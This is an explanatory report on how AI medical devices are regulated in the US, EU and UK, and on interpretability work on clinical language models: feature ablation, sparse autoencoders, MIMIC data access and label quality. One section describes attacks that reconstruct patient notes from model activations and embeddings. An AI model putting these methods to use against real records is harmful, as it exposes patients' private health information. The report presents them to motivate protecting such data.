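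The FDA's most detailed advice on AI in these submissions, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is still a draft, and its web page is labelled "Not for implementation". The draft recommends what documentation to submit and how to manage risk over the whole life of a product. On 1 October 2026 the agency listed finalising it among its top priorities for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The draft's appendices cover usability evaluation and include an example of a model card, a short standard summary of what a model is for, how its makers built it and how well it performs. A model card does not explain any individual patient's result.

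*Interpretability without actionability* says the draft and the EU's AI Act assume that people who can interpret a model can also correct its errors, and it disputes this assumption.

None of the examples in the decision-support guidance uses a model's activations to explain its output. Commercial fracture-detection products draw a box around the suspected injury and name its type (Barbosa, Carvalho and colleagues, *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, 2026). The box helps because a radiologist can look at that part of the film and disagree, but it is an output of the model and does not show how the model reached it. It is unclear whether any authorised device uses its model's activations to explain its results.

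### Generative devices

MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the American market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Two tools that draft chest X-ray reports, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read, received the FDA's breakthrough designation earlier that year, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The designation is meant to speed up development and review but does not permit a company to sell the product.

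FDA's August discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, proposes to judge a device's risk by what it does, from giving information to acting on its own, and by how much harm a wrong output could cause. Testing every possible input is impractical for such a device, so the agency is considering an approach modelled on how doctors train and qualify. According to Mondaq, the device would first be tested on benchmarks of clinical knowledge, safety behaviour and communication. The manufacturer would then confirm its performance under realistic conditions, which might mean testing it on past patient data, running it alongside normal care without influencing that care, or conducting a prospective study.

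This assesses behaviour, so an outsider could do it on a model whose weights are secret. For devices built on another company's model, the paper also raises the possibility of submitting a file about that model to the agency. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), the file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each device's sponsor would still have to show independently that the device is safe and effective. The FDA took comments until 19 October 2026 and has yet to issue formal advice. Taylor reports that drafting guidance on generative AI is one of the agency's priorities for the coming year.

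### Disclosure through the record system

A 2024 federal rule on health IT requires companies that sell certified electronic record systems to let users see a set of "source attributes" for the predictive tools they supply, whether or not those tools count as medical devices. The attributes include the tool's purpose, its inputs, how its developer validated it and how well it performed. This information is again about the system as a whole, so a hospital could learn from it that a sepsis alert uses orders for blood cultures, which may be the most useful single fact about the alert, but not why the alert went off for one patient.

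In December 2025 the federal health IT office proposed removing these requirements as part of a wider deregulation. A hospital that depends on the disclosures should check whether the repeal has taken effect, and could require the same information in its contract with the vendor.

### The European Union

European law has no exemption for software whose reasoning a clinician can review. If a manufacturer intends its software for diagnosis or treatment, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 applies. Software that informs such decisions generally falls into a risk class that requires an outside assessor, called a notified body, to check it before sale. Manufacturers of AI devices, like those of any other medical device, must provide clinical evidence, manage risks and supply instructions for use.

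The AI Act adds a second set of duties. It classes an AI system as high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that a notified body must assess under certain existing laws, including the Medical Device Regulation. Most diagnostic AI is therefore high-risk. To limit duplication, the Act lets a manufacturer combine the two sets of technical documents and have a single notified body assess both.

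Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for its deployer, here the hospital, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. They must also describe the system's technical capabilities for explaining its output, but only "where applicable", so a manufacturer whose system has none could argue that it has nothing to describe.

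Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly and override it. The article mentions interpretation tools as something to take into account but does not require any particular one. Barbosa and colleagues conclude that the Act prescribes no specific technique, such as heatmaps, but that explanation methods may help a manufacturer comply. They cite a review that found no specific methods in the FDA's framework or in European and American privacy law.

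The Act provides for access to a model's internals in one situation. If a notified body has exhausted all other reasonable means of checking that a system complies, and they have proved insufficient, it can make a reasoned request for access to the trained model and its relevant parameters. This rule extends to medical devices. It does not oblige the manufacturer to study the model's activations or to show doctors anything about them. It could still cause trouble for a company that builds its product on someone else's closed model, because that company may have no parameters to hand over.

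The 2026 Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act, postponed these duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Until August 2028, manufacturers of diagnostic AI mainly have to comply with the Medical Device Regulation.

### A patient's right to an explanation

Article 86 lets a person obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, but only if the decision is based on a system listed in Annex III. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and they must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. An ordinary diagnostic device is high-risk through product law rather than Annex III, so a patient whose X-ray it misreads has no claim under Article 86.

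The annex lists systems for triaging emergency patients and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services. A tool that sets the order in which emergency department patients see a doctor is clearly covered. A sepsis alert is harder to classify because it monitors patients for one condition, but a high score also moves a patient up the doctor's queue. A court could reasonably decide either way.

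Where the right to an explanation applies, the hospital has to answer, not the manufacturer. It could tell the patient that software scored their risk as low, that the nurse therefore placed them behind others, and which symptoms and measurements the nurse considered. To do that, the hospital needs a good record of what happened and needs to know which data the software used, and a probe or an autoencoder would add little.

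Data protection law gives a separate right, which already applies. In case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The EU Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step in the calculation would be enough. A counterfactual explanation, which tells the person how far different data would have led to a different result, might be. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the customer's interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

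The ruling covers only fully automated decisions, so it usually won't apply to a diagnosis that a doctor makes with the help of software. But in a 2023 case, the same court treated a credit score as an automated decision because lenders relied heavily on it. By analogy, a hospital whose staff almost always follow a triage score might have to explain the score even though a nurse confirms each one. This is an inference from a credit case, but a hospital should still be able to say what would have changed the result.

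### The United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical software in Great Britain under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. The AI Act does not apply there, although British companies that sell in the EU must follow it. The agency has been examining explanation through its AI Airlock, a programme for testing regulatory questions before it settles policy. MHRA's *AI Airlock Explainability Simulation Report* describes a workshop on what explainability means to different groups and how far explanations should go. The resulting recommendations for updating the agency's policy and guidance place no duty on manufacturers.

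### Editing a model after clearance

Suppose the FDA has cleared the chest X-ray model through a 510(k), and the manufacturer later discovers that the fluid score depends partly on the mark that portable scanners print in the corner of the film. Its engineers find a feature that responds to the mark and ablate it every time the model runs, leaving the weights as they were at clearance.

Under US regulations, the manufacturer of a cleared device needs a new 510(k) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use. The wording concerns the effect of a change, not how it was engineered. One can infer from this general rule that the ablation counts as a change to the device, because the same film can now receive a different score. Steering would count for the same reason.

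FDA guidance on software changes treats a fix more leniently if it only returns a device to its cleared specification. The manufacturer would have a weak case for calling this edit such a fix, because the edited model behaves in a new way. The model already relied on the mark when the FDA cleared it, and the performance figures in the submission included whatever the mark contributed.

The decision then depends on test results. Imagine that the manufacturer runs the old and new versions on 1,000 films:

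| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Films with fluid that the model catches (of 100) | 80 | 76 |
| Films without fluid that it clears (of 900) | 810 | 846 |
| All films read correctly | 89.0% | 92.2% |

Overall accuracy has improved, but the model now misses four more patients with fluid. Four is the net change, so the edit might have caught three effusions that the old version missed while missing seven that it used to find. A change in how many sick patients a device misses could clearly affect its safety, so the manufacturer should expect to file a new 510(k).

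A predetermined change control plan describes future modifications to a device, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. The FDA authorises the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes the plan covers without a new application for each, though some modifications still need one (Mondaq, *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*). The FDA's final guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

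A manufacturer can't plan for a specific shortcut it hasn't discovered, but it could propose a general category of change, such as removing the model's dependence on scanner markings, and promise to release an update only if sensitivity falls by no more than one percentage point. It is uncertain whether the FDA would accept so broad a category. The edit in the table would fail that limit anyway, so the manufacturer would have to file with the FDA or find a better fix, such as blacking out the corner of every film before the model receives it. That change would also need testing, but a reviewer could easily understand it.

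For the ablation, a convincing file would probably contain the following. This list too is an inference from what device review is for:

- a description of the edit precise enough to reproduce, with the layer, the feature and the conditions under which it is active
- evidence that the feature responds to the mark, for example from films to which the engineers had digitally added or removed it
- results before and after on films that played no part in choosing the feature, including every film that the model used to read correctly and now gets wrong
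- the same results separately for portable and fixed scanners, for each hospital and for the main patient groups
- a revised risk analysis, and new performance figures for the label

Only the first two items involve interpretability. They show the reviewer what the manufacturer did and why, while the case for safety depends on the error counts.

In the EU, the manufacturer would need to tell the notified body that certified the device about a change that could affect its safety or performance. Once the AI Act's duties apply, an edit will count as a "substantial modification" and require a new assessment if it affects the system's compliance and the manufacturer did not plan for it in the original assessment. A hospital that obtains a model's weights and makes such an edit legally becomes the provider and takes on the manufacturer's obligations.

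## Getting access to the model and to patient data

To find or ablate a feature in a medical model, researchers need a copy of its weights and some patient records to run through it. The company that built the model decides who gets the weights, and the hospital that treated the patients decides who sees the records, within privacy law. Researchers who are refused either one tend to use the same few small models and the records of a single hospital in Boston, which limits how far their findings generalize.

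### What an interface allows

Someone who can reach a model only through an interface can still run useful tests by sending it inputs and reading its outputs. In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) asked nine models yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, then reworded the questions without changing their meaning. Two closed models, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, had flip rates (how often rewording changed the answer) of 19.3% and 22.8% on the 500 hardest questions. In another test, the researchers replaced the X-ray with a plain grey image. MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, gave the same answer to 85% of the questions, which suggests that it often relied on the wording rather than the X-ray. Both tests need only the model's answers, as does changing a patient's race in a note to see whether the advice changes.

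Sadanandan and Behzadan needed the weights of a smaller model, MedGemma 4B, to investigate why it changed its answers. They recorded its activations at one layer, found a sparse autoencoder feature that tracked how the question was phrased, and removed that feature's contribution. They could not have done this with GPT-5-mini or Claude, because outsiders cannot read or change those models' activations.

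Some companies sell access to embeddings, which are lists of numbers that each summarise a whole text, and a researcher can train a probe on them. But the embeddings usually come from a separate model, so the probe's results are not evidence about the model that answers the doctor.

### Open models and ready-made autoencoders

Four families of open models come up repeatedly in this research. Gemma, from Google, and Qwen, from Alibaba, are general-purpose. Google made MedGemma by training Gemma 3 further on medical text and images. Microsoft's MAIRA-2 drafts the findings section of a chest X-ray report.

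A model that can be downloaded may still have restrictions on its use. Microsoft licenses MAIRA-2 for research only. Google releases MedGemma under its own terms for health models, and Gemma 2 and 3 under terms that prohibit certain uses. Alibaba lets anyone modify its 27-billion-parameter model and use it commercially, but places restrictions on the 2.4-trillion-parameter version, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*.

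Training sparse autoencoders for every layer of a model is expensive, so medical researchers often use published ones. *Gemma Scope* (Google DeepMind, 2024) provides them for Gemma 2, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) for Gemma 3, and Alibaba's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) for Qwen models.

| Suite | Models covered | Text used to train the autoencoders | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | Google's own | CC BY 4.0 |
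| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters | Google's own, plus replies to public chat prompts | CC BY 4.0 |
| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | Alibaba's own | Qwen's own, with restrictions |

CC BY 4.0 lets anyone reuse the autoencoders, even commercially, if they give credit. Qwen's model card is much stricter and prohibits using interpretability tools "for non-scientific research purposes to interfere with model capabilities". A hospital that ablated a feature in a Qwen model during routine care might well breach this clause, even if the model itself has a permissive licence, as SemiAnalysis reports Qwen3.5 does. The project's owner also reserves the final say on what the clause means.

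Outsiders can't check how much medical writing Google's and Alibaba's training text contains. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a suite of sparse autoencoders for the chat versions of Qwen3. The suite uses a public collection of educational web pages, so outsiders can check what the text contains.

None of these suites was made for MedGemma or MAIRA-2. Sadanandan and Behzadan applied Gemma Scope 2 to MedGemma 4B, although they mistakenly describe both as based on Gemma 2. They report that the autoencoder left only 0.54% of the variance in the activations unexplained. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) reports a reconstruction error of about 14% for Gemma Scope 2 on Gemma 3, the family Google made it for, and about 34% for Qwen-Scope on Qwen3-8B. A borrowed autoencoder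 is unlikely to fit so much better than one used as intended, so the two papers are probably measuring different things. Anyone borrowing an autoencoder should measure the error on their own notes.

### From small open models to the hospital's closed one

Hospitals may use models whose internals only the company that makes them can inspect. Columbia University's *Attestation Language*, for example, permits staff to enter patient data into approved tools such as the university's Enterprise GPT. Findings about a small Gemma model may not apply to a tool like that.

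Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave models 60 written triage cases and asked for either a free-text answer or a choice between four lettered options. The 4B version of Gemma 3 was 17 percentage points more accurate in free text, while the 12B version was 10 points less accurate. In the team's earlier work on closed models, GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models recognised an asthma emergency every time in free text but at most 24% of the time when they had to pick a letter. Two Claude models did no worse with letters. The team analysed the internals of only the open models, so the analysis can't explain why the closed ones differed.

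A finding from an open model is a good reason to test a closed one. In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) found a feature in Gemma 2 that links Black patients with cocaine use and incarceration. A hospital can't look for that feature in a closed model, but it can send the model the same notes with the patient's race changed and count how often the answer changes.

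Open-weight models can now be very large. Alibaba has published one with 2.4 trillion parameters, but few hospitals or university groups could run it, let alone train autoencoders for it.

### Getting patient records

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, lets a hospital share records without each patient's permission once it has de-identified them. Under the Safe Harbor method, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, record numbers and exact dates. It must also have no actual knowledge that what remains could identify someone. The hospital can instead have an expert determine that the risk of identification is very small.

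*MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) used Safe Harbor to de-identify 331,794 discharge summaries and 2.3 million radiology reports from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The team ran hand-written rules and a neural network over the notes and substituted three underscores for anything that either one marked. Earlier work had found that this approach catches 99.9% of identifiers in radiology reports, and a manual review of discharge summaries found none left. Even at 99.9%, if every radiology report had contained one identifier, the approach would have missed about 2,300.

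The notes come from MIMIC, a family of databases that researchers get through PhysioNet, a platform run from MIT. An applicant takes a course on research with human subjects, names a reference and signs a data use agreement. This process can be slow, and PhysioNet's *2026 News* (2026) warned in June of significant delays because of staffing changes. According to its *Access Restrictions Under DOJ Data Security Program* (2025), PhysioNet also blocks users in China, Russia, Iran and three other countries from certain datasets to comply with a US rule on exporting sensitive data.

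PhysioNet's licence allows only scientific research. Users may not try to identify anyone or share their access, and they must report any identifying information they find. They also agree to publish the code behind their papers. Tuning a commercial product on MIMIC may not count as research.

The rules on outside AI services matter most for interpretability work. PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) states that the agreement prohibits sharing the data with third parties, including through an API (a connection that lets a program send requests to another company's model). It strongly recommends running language models locally. It also says that if people use cloud services anyway, the service must not retain the data, train on it or let staff read it, which is hard to reconcile with the prohibition. PhysioNet's 2023 notice, *Responsible use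 of MIMIC data with online services like GPT*, suggested Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service with human review switched off. The 2025 notice does not recommend any platform and warns that even "zero retention" services may log or cache text. The safe course is to keep the notes on one's own machines.

### Why MIMIC dominates, and what that costs

De-identifying free text is costly and complicated. Johnson and colleagues have already done it, but few other hospitals offer anything comparable. *The shaky foundations of large language models and foundation models* (Wornow, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 84 models built for medical records and found that almost all the language models trained on clinical notes had used MIMIC-III, an older release with about 2 million notes written between 2001 and 2012 in the same hospital's intensive care unit. The models that seemed to perform best had been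 trained on private records instead, and outsiders couldn't study them because their developers had not released the weights.

Prediction models for intensive care show the same dependence. *Dynamic Prediction of Patient Outcomes in the Intensive Care Unit*, a review of 36 studies, counted 21 that had used some version of MIMIC. Only four of the 36 had validated their model on outside data.

Models often do worse on data from hospitals they weren't trained on. *Leveraging MIMIC Datasets for Better Digital Health* (2025) cites a fall of 0.12 in AUROC when researchers tested MIMIC-trained models on eICU, another intensive care database. In Sadanandan and Behzadan's tests, MedGemma 4B answered 88.3% of questions correctly on X-rays from Boston, 59.0% on X-rays from Valencia and 57.2% on X-rays from Hanoi. This gap could also reflect differences in the questions, which came from different sources,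 or the fact that Google had included MIMIC X-rays in MedGemma's training data.

If every note comes from one hospital, nobody can train a probe to tell hospitals apart, and a feature that responds to that hospital's note template may look like a feature for illness. An autoencoder trained on MIMIC notes would probably devote some features to the three underscores, which live records don't contain. A model can't learn from MIMIC-III about diseases or treatments that appeared after 2012, such as Covid-19.

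A hospital studying its own tool can avoid most of this by running the analysis on its own notes, inside its own network. Other researchers then can't check the work on the same data, but the results at least describe the hospital's own patients.

### Where patient text escapes

Patient text can leak at several points while researchers are labelling features. Ahsan and Wallace, whose procedure is fairly standard, ran MIMIC-III discharge summaries through Gemma 2, passed the activations through Gemma Scope, collected the excerpts that activated a feature most strongly, and had another language model describe what those excerpts had in common.

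A note can reveal who a patient is even if it contains none of the 18 identifiers listed by HIPAA. For example, if a note says "Patient fell from the church roof while repairing the bell," many people in the town would know who the patient was.

The team first saves the model's activations for the note. Gemma 2 2B produces 2,304 numbers per layer for each token (a word or fragment of a word). A summary of 2,000 tokens takes up about 9 megabytes for one layer, and all the summaries in MIMIC-IV-Note would need about 3 terabytes. These files should stay on the machine that holds the notes, not in rented storage, because the text can often be recovered from them even though they look like meaningless numbers. Alternatively, the team can compute the activations, use them and delete them. To train their probe for race, Ahsan and Wallace needed only each feature's highest value in a note. Keeping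 just those values discards the word order and most of the detail, but the values should not be treated as anonymous.

Next, the team ranks excerpts by how active a feature is on them. These excerpts are patient text, and ranking can favour unusual details. If there is a feature for falls from buildings, a fall from a church roof may be at the top of its list. The team can save the note's identifier and the position of the words instead of the text itself. Johnson and colleagues gave every note in MIMIC-IV-Note a unique identifier, so another credentialed researcher could rebuild the excerpt from their own copy. Taking at most one excerpt per patient also prevents several excerpts from adding up to one person's medical history.

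A language model then reads the excerpts and writes a label. Ahsan and Wallace gave it ten excerpts on which a feature was most active and ten on which it was inactive. To score the label, they used 15 more from each third of the activation range and an equal number of inactive ones. At about 110 excerpts per feature, labelling all 16,000 features of a dictionary would mean sending about 1.8 million excerpts, many of them overlapping, to whoever runs the labelling model. PhysioNet's agreement prohibits sharing them this way with a commercial API. Ahsan and Wallace used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model that a university can run on its own servers. Using the existing public labels would also avoid the problem, but they come from general text and can be badly wrong for clinical notes. Someone should also read the new labels before releasing them, because a label such as "repairing church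 bells" reveals as much about the patient as the excerpt did.

Researchers often publish a model's features online for others to browse. Neuronpedia, a public website, shows the features of Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope with labels and example text. This works well when the examples come from web pages, but posting MIMIC excerpts there would give them to people who never signed the data use agreement. A team can instead publish only the labels and activation statistics, or show invented notes that activate the same features. It can also offer the full version to credentialed users through PhysioNet. Pasting a real note into an online tool to see which features it activates would also leak patient data, even if nobody publishes the result.

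Patient notes quoted in papers need the same care. Ahsan and Wallace's paper includes a figure with short excerpts from de-identified discharge summaries. A few words around "cocaine" are unlikely to identify anyone, but an unusual detail such as the church roof would be more likely to.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues avoided all of these risks by using written cases instead of patient records, so they could publish their data along with their code. The disadvantage is that written cases lack the templates, abbreviations and copied text that a model might use as shortcuts.

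### Recovering records from activations and autoencoders

An attacker can often reconstruct a text from a language model's activations if the model's weights are open. A model such as Gemma processes text from left to right, so its activations at the first token depend only on that token. The attacker can try every token in the vocabulary until the activations match, then do the same for the second token, and so on. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so a 100-token excerpt would take at most about 25.6 million tries, which is feasible. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues developed an efficient version of this attack in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) and recovered exact inputs from several models. They used general text, but the method doesn't depend on the subject, so it would probably work on clinical notes too.

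Embeddings of clinical notes can reveal names in the notes. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues trained a model to guess a text from its embedding, embed the guess, and correct it repeatedly. The model recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly. It also recovered most of the full names in MIMIC notes, where invented names had been used to fill the blanks left by de-identification. A hospital that stores embeddings of its notes should therefore protect the embeddings as it protects the notes.

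A stored activation can also reveal information about a patient without anyone reconstructing the note. In Ahsan and Wallace's data, only 4.3% of notes mentioned race, yet the activity of a single feature in Gemma 2 9B predicted whether the patient was Black or white with an AUROC of 0.72. The notes that did mention race may account for some of this performance.

Recovering patient records from a model trained on them is harder, because its weights combine what it learned from thousands of patients. Lehman, Jain and colleagues tested this in *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* (2021). They put invented names into MIMIC-III notes, trained a small language model on the notes, and tried to recover which patients had which conditions. Simple methods failed to extract anything meaningful, but the researchers warned that more sophisticated attacks might succeed.

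There appears to be no comparable test of a sparse autoencoder trained on patient notes, so the risk there is an extrapolation. If thousands of patients have falls, the autoencoder's direction for falls isn't specific to any one of them. But a feature that was active on only one patient's note could end up with a direction very close to that note's activations, and an attacker might then recover some of the words. The risk should be greatest for a wide autoencoder trained on few notes. A sensible precaution would be to count the patients whose notes activate each feature and delete features with only a handful of patients, but nobody seems to have tested whether this is enough.

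In its *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024), PhysioNet treats any model derived from MIMIC as sensitive and asks researchers to share it only on PhysioNet, under the original agreement. The wording covers autoencoders and probes, although the guidelines don't mention them. *Clinical sentiment analysis of ICU notes*, for example, describes a model that its developers trained privately and planned to offer only to credentialed users. A team that uses Google's Gemma Scope autoencoders faces fewer restrictions on sharing them, because Google didn't train them specifically on MIMIC. The team can pass them on to anyone, as long as it withholds excerpts from its own patients' records and the activations computed from those records.

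## Building and labelling features for clinical text

A hospital that has a language model's weights and a set of notes needs a sparse autoencoder to study the model's features. It can download one trained on general text, or train its own on medical text, which takes tens of millions of tokens and a fair amount of trial and error. Someone then has to work out what the features mean in a clinical note.

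### Using a ready-made autoencoder

Ahsan and Wallace used Gemma Scope autoencoders with about 16,000 features, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, roughly the middle of each model. Google had trained these autoencoders on the base models, but Ahsan and Wallace studied the instruction-tuned versions, which is another reason to check first how well the autoencoders fit the models.

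The choice of layer can reverse a result, though the middle layer is a common default. Fraile Navarro and colleagues examined Gemma 3 at four depths (about 27%, 50%, 65% and 85%) to test whether medical features stay steadier than randomly chosen ones when a triage question changes from free text to multiple choice. In the 12B model, the medical features were steadier at the two later layers but less steady at the two earlier ones, which include the middle layer. For Qwen3-8B, the team tried four layers and used reconstruction error to choose between them.

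They also found their medical features without relying on anyone's labels. They ran 60 medical prompts and 30 non-medical ones written in a patient's voice through Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-8B, and recorded each feature's peak activation on each prompt. They kept features that were active on at least 70% of the medical prompts and at most 10% of the non-medical ones, then took the three with the largest difference in average peak activation between the two sets. This method works for any concept that one can write contrasting prompts for, but the features it finds may be broad. These three distinguish medical text from other text, so they needed separate probes to study urgency. They also tested the features on the same 60 medical prompts they had used to select them, and concede that separate prompts would have been better.

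### Training one on medical text

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, argue that general training text forces an autoencoder to use its limited number of features on common, generic patterns. Restricting the text to medicine should free those features for clinical concepts. All three authors worked at Parsed, a company in London. Their procedure was as follows:

1. Collect the text. They combined six public sets of medical questions and answers, with 195,000 examples and about 50 million tokens in total. They put every example into the same format, so that the autoencoder would not need features for differences in layout.
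2. Choose a layer. They used layer 20 of both Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B.
3. Run the text through the model, collect the activations and rescale them to a standard average size.
4. Choose the number of features. They tried 16,384 and 65,536 for the smaller model, and seven sizes up to 1,048,576 for the larger one.
5. Choose how many features should be active on an average token. Their targets ranged from 20 to about 650, with higher targets for larger autoencoders.
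6. Train. They used 49 million tokens, about one pass through the text, and phased in the sparsity penalty over the first 5,000 steps, roughly a fifth of the run.

Their autoencoders use JumpReLU, a design that avoids shrinkage by giving each feature its own threshold and leaving its strength unchanged above it.

The recipe's weak point is its text, because about 183,000 of the 195,000 examples are questions from medical entrance exams. These mostly describe one tidy case in complete sentences, while discharge summaries are full of abbreviations, lists and paragraphs copied from earlier notes.

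Modi, Krull and Johnson (2026), at Ohio State University, trained on real notes instead. To study how reliably models reason about cancer cases, they trained autoencoders for MedGemma-27B and OpenBioLLM-70B, another open medical model, on a billion tokens from 50,000 MIMIC-IV notes. That is an average of 20,000 tokens a note, far more than an ordinary discharge summary contains, so they may have used the same notes several times. If so, the autoencoders were trained on much less than a billion tokens of distinct text.

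In MedGemma, strongly active features encoded which word was present, and weakly active ones encoded its meaning in context. In OpenBioLLM, this information was spread evenly across strongly and weakly active features. Someone who inspected only the strongest features in MedGemma might therefore learn little more than which words the note contains. Because the models differ in this way, a method of choosing features that works for one may not work for the other.

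### Measuring reconstruction

One standard measure is the fraction of variance explained,

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x - \hat{x})}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}$$

where $x$ and $\hat{x}$ are again the activations and their reconstruction, and Var adds up the variance of every number in the list. A perfect autoencoder scores 1.

This measure treats all variation alike, although some of it may matter a great deal to the model and some hardly at all. A second test therefore puts the reconstruction in place of the activations, lets the model run on, and records how much worse it becomes at predicting the next token. If $L_x$ is the model's prediction loss with its own activations, $L_{\hat{x}}$ the loss with the reconstruction and $L_0$ the loss with all the activations at that layer set to zero, then

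$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\hat{x}} - L_x}{L_0 - L_x}$$

Suppose the loss is 2.0 for the original model, 2.3 with the autoencoder's output inserted, and 8.0 with the layer set to zero. The loss recovered is 1 − 0.3/6, or 95%. This figure is flattering because setting a whole layer to zero damages the model so badly that almost anything looks good by comparison. It is better to also report the rise from 2.0 to 2.3. O'Neill and colleagues cite a case in which other researchers inserted the output of a 16-million-feature autoencoder into GPT-4, and its predictions worsened to about the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

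On their medical text, their own autoencoders explained 15 to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope's at comparable sparsity and recovered more of the loss. Some advantage is expected, since they trained on this kind of text and Google did not. They also describe no held-out set, so part of the gain could come from testing on training examples. The result is good evidence that a general autoencoder misses a lot in medical exam questions, but we don't yet know how much a hospital would gain on its own notes.

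They also tried to predict each autoencoder's reconstruction error from the activations with a linear map. If the map predicts the error well, the autoencoder has probably missed some features that it could have learned. The medical autoencoders' errors were harder to predict than Gemma Scope's, which supports the argument for medical text. But by the paper's own definitions, when the predicted error is added to each reconstruction, Gemma Scope leaves less variance unexplained than the medical autoencoders do. The paper also claims in its discussion that the medical features are better for steering, but it reports no steering results.

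### Why general labels mislead

When Ahsan and Wallace compared Neuronpedia's labels with the passages in discharge summaries that activated the most frequently active features, they found several labels wrong for clinical text or too loose. They then produced new ones:

| Label from general text | Label from discharge summaries |
|---|---|
| Vehicle maintenance and repairs | Medical procedures and replacements, often of valves or other devices |
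| Highway development and improvements | Vascular access, dialysis and blood flow |
| Items and services that need stock management | Administrative steps in care, such as scheduling and discharge |

The vehicle feature was active on "aortic valve replacement", "mitral valve replacement" and "tube change". Its examples on Neuronpedia include a sentence about drives that should be replaced. The feature therefore probably responds to replacing a part of something, and each label describes the parts that come up in one kind of text. The highway feature was active on words such as "bypass", which can mean a road or an operation. A hospital that searched the public labels for "heart valve" would have missed the vehicle feature. One that saw "vehicle repairs" among the features active on a cardiac patient's note might have thought the model was malfunctioning.

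After an open language model had written each new label from sample excerpts, the researchers checked it with a detection test. A language model reads further excerpts, with only the label to go by, and decides whether the feature was active on each. Precision $P$ is the share of the excerpts it picks that really did activate the feature, and recall $R$ is the share of activating excerpts that it picks. A common summary of the two is

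$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Suppose the test has 45 active and 45 inactive excerpts. With the label "vehicle repairs", the language model would probably pick none of the heart valve excerpts, for a score of 0. With the new label, it might pick 36 of the active excerpts and 4 of the inactive ones. That gives a precision of 90%, a recall of 80% and an $F_1$ of 0.85.

A vague label can also get a respectable score. The procedure produced the label "Terms related to diagnoses, symptoms, or procedures", which fits nearly every paragraph of a discharge summary. A language model that picked all 90 excerpts would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%, giving an $F_1$ of 0.67, which is the score to beat on a balanced test. Ahsan and Wallace publish no detection scores, so the case for their new labels rests on the examples, which are persuasive.

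Relabelling on notes can make a label too narrow. The procedure labelled one feature as responding to patients who are Russian or speak Russian, but the researchers checked by hand and found that it responded to any ethnicity. A detection test with randomly chosen inactive excerpts is poor at catching labels that are too broad, because most of those excerpts are about something else entirely. The test needs near misses, which for the valve feature might include a repaired valve, a replaced hip and a patient receiving replacement potassium. For a feature that supposedly responds to white patients, an obvious near miss is "white blood cell", which did activate the features of this kind that the researchers found.

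O'Neill and colleagues used a fuller procedure to label features. They sampled excerpts from every level of activation, not only the highest, and also showed the labelling model which words each feature made Gemma more likely to produce next. Their examples include features for infectious mononucleosis (an $F_1$ of 1.00) and taste sensations (0.94). But the Gemma Scope features they cite as uninformative scored just as well, including one for the word "often" (0.98) and one for forms of "get" (0.99). The score measures how well a label predicts activation, and activation on a common word is easy to predict. Their list of clinically relevant features also includes one labelled "Lapse" (0.97), which was active on both a prolapsed heart valve and a prolapsed uterus, so it looks more like a feature for a sequence of letters than for a disease.

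### Signs that something has gone wrong

With too little training text, some features are never active and others are active on only one patient's notes. Reconstruction is also clearly worse on held-out notes than on the training notes. The held-out notes should come from patients who are not in the training set, because staff copy text between notes for the same patient.

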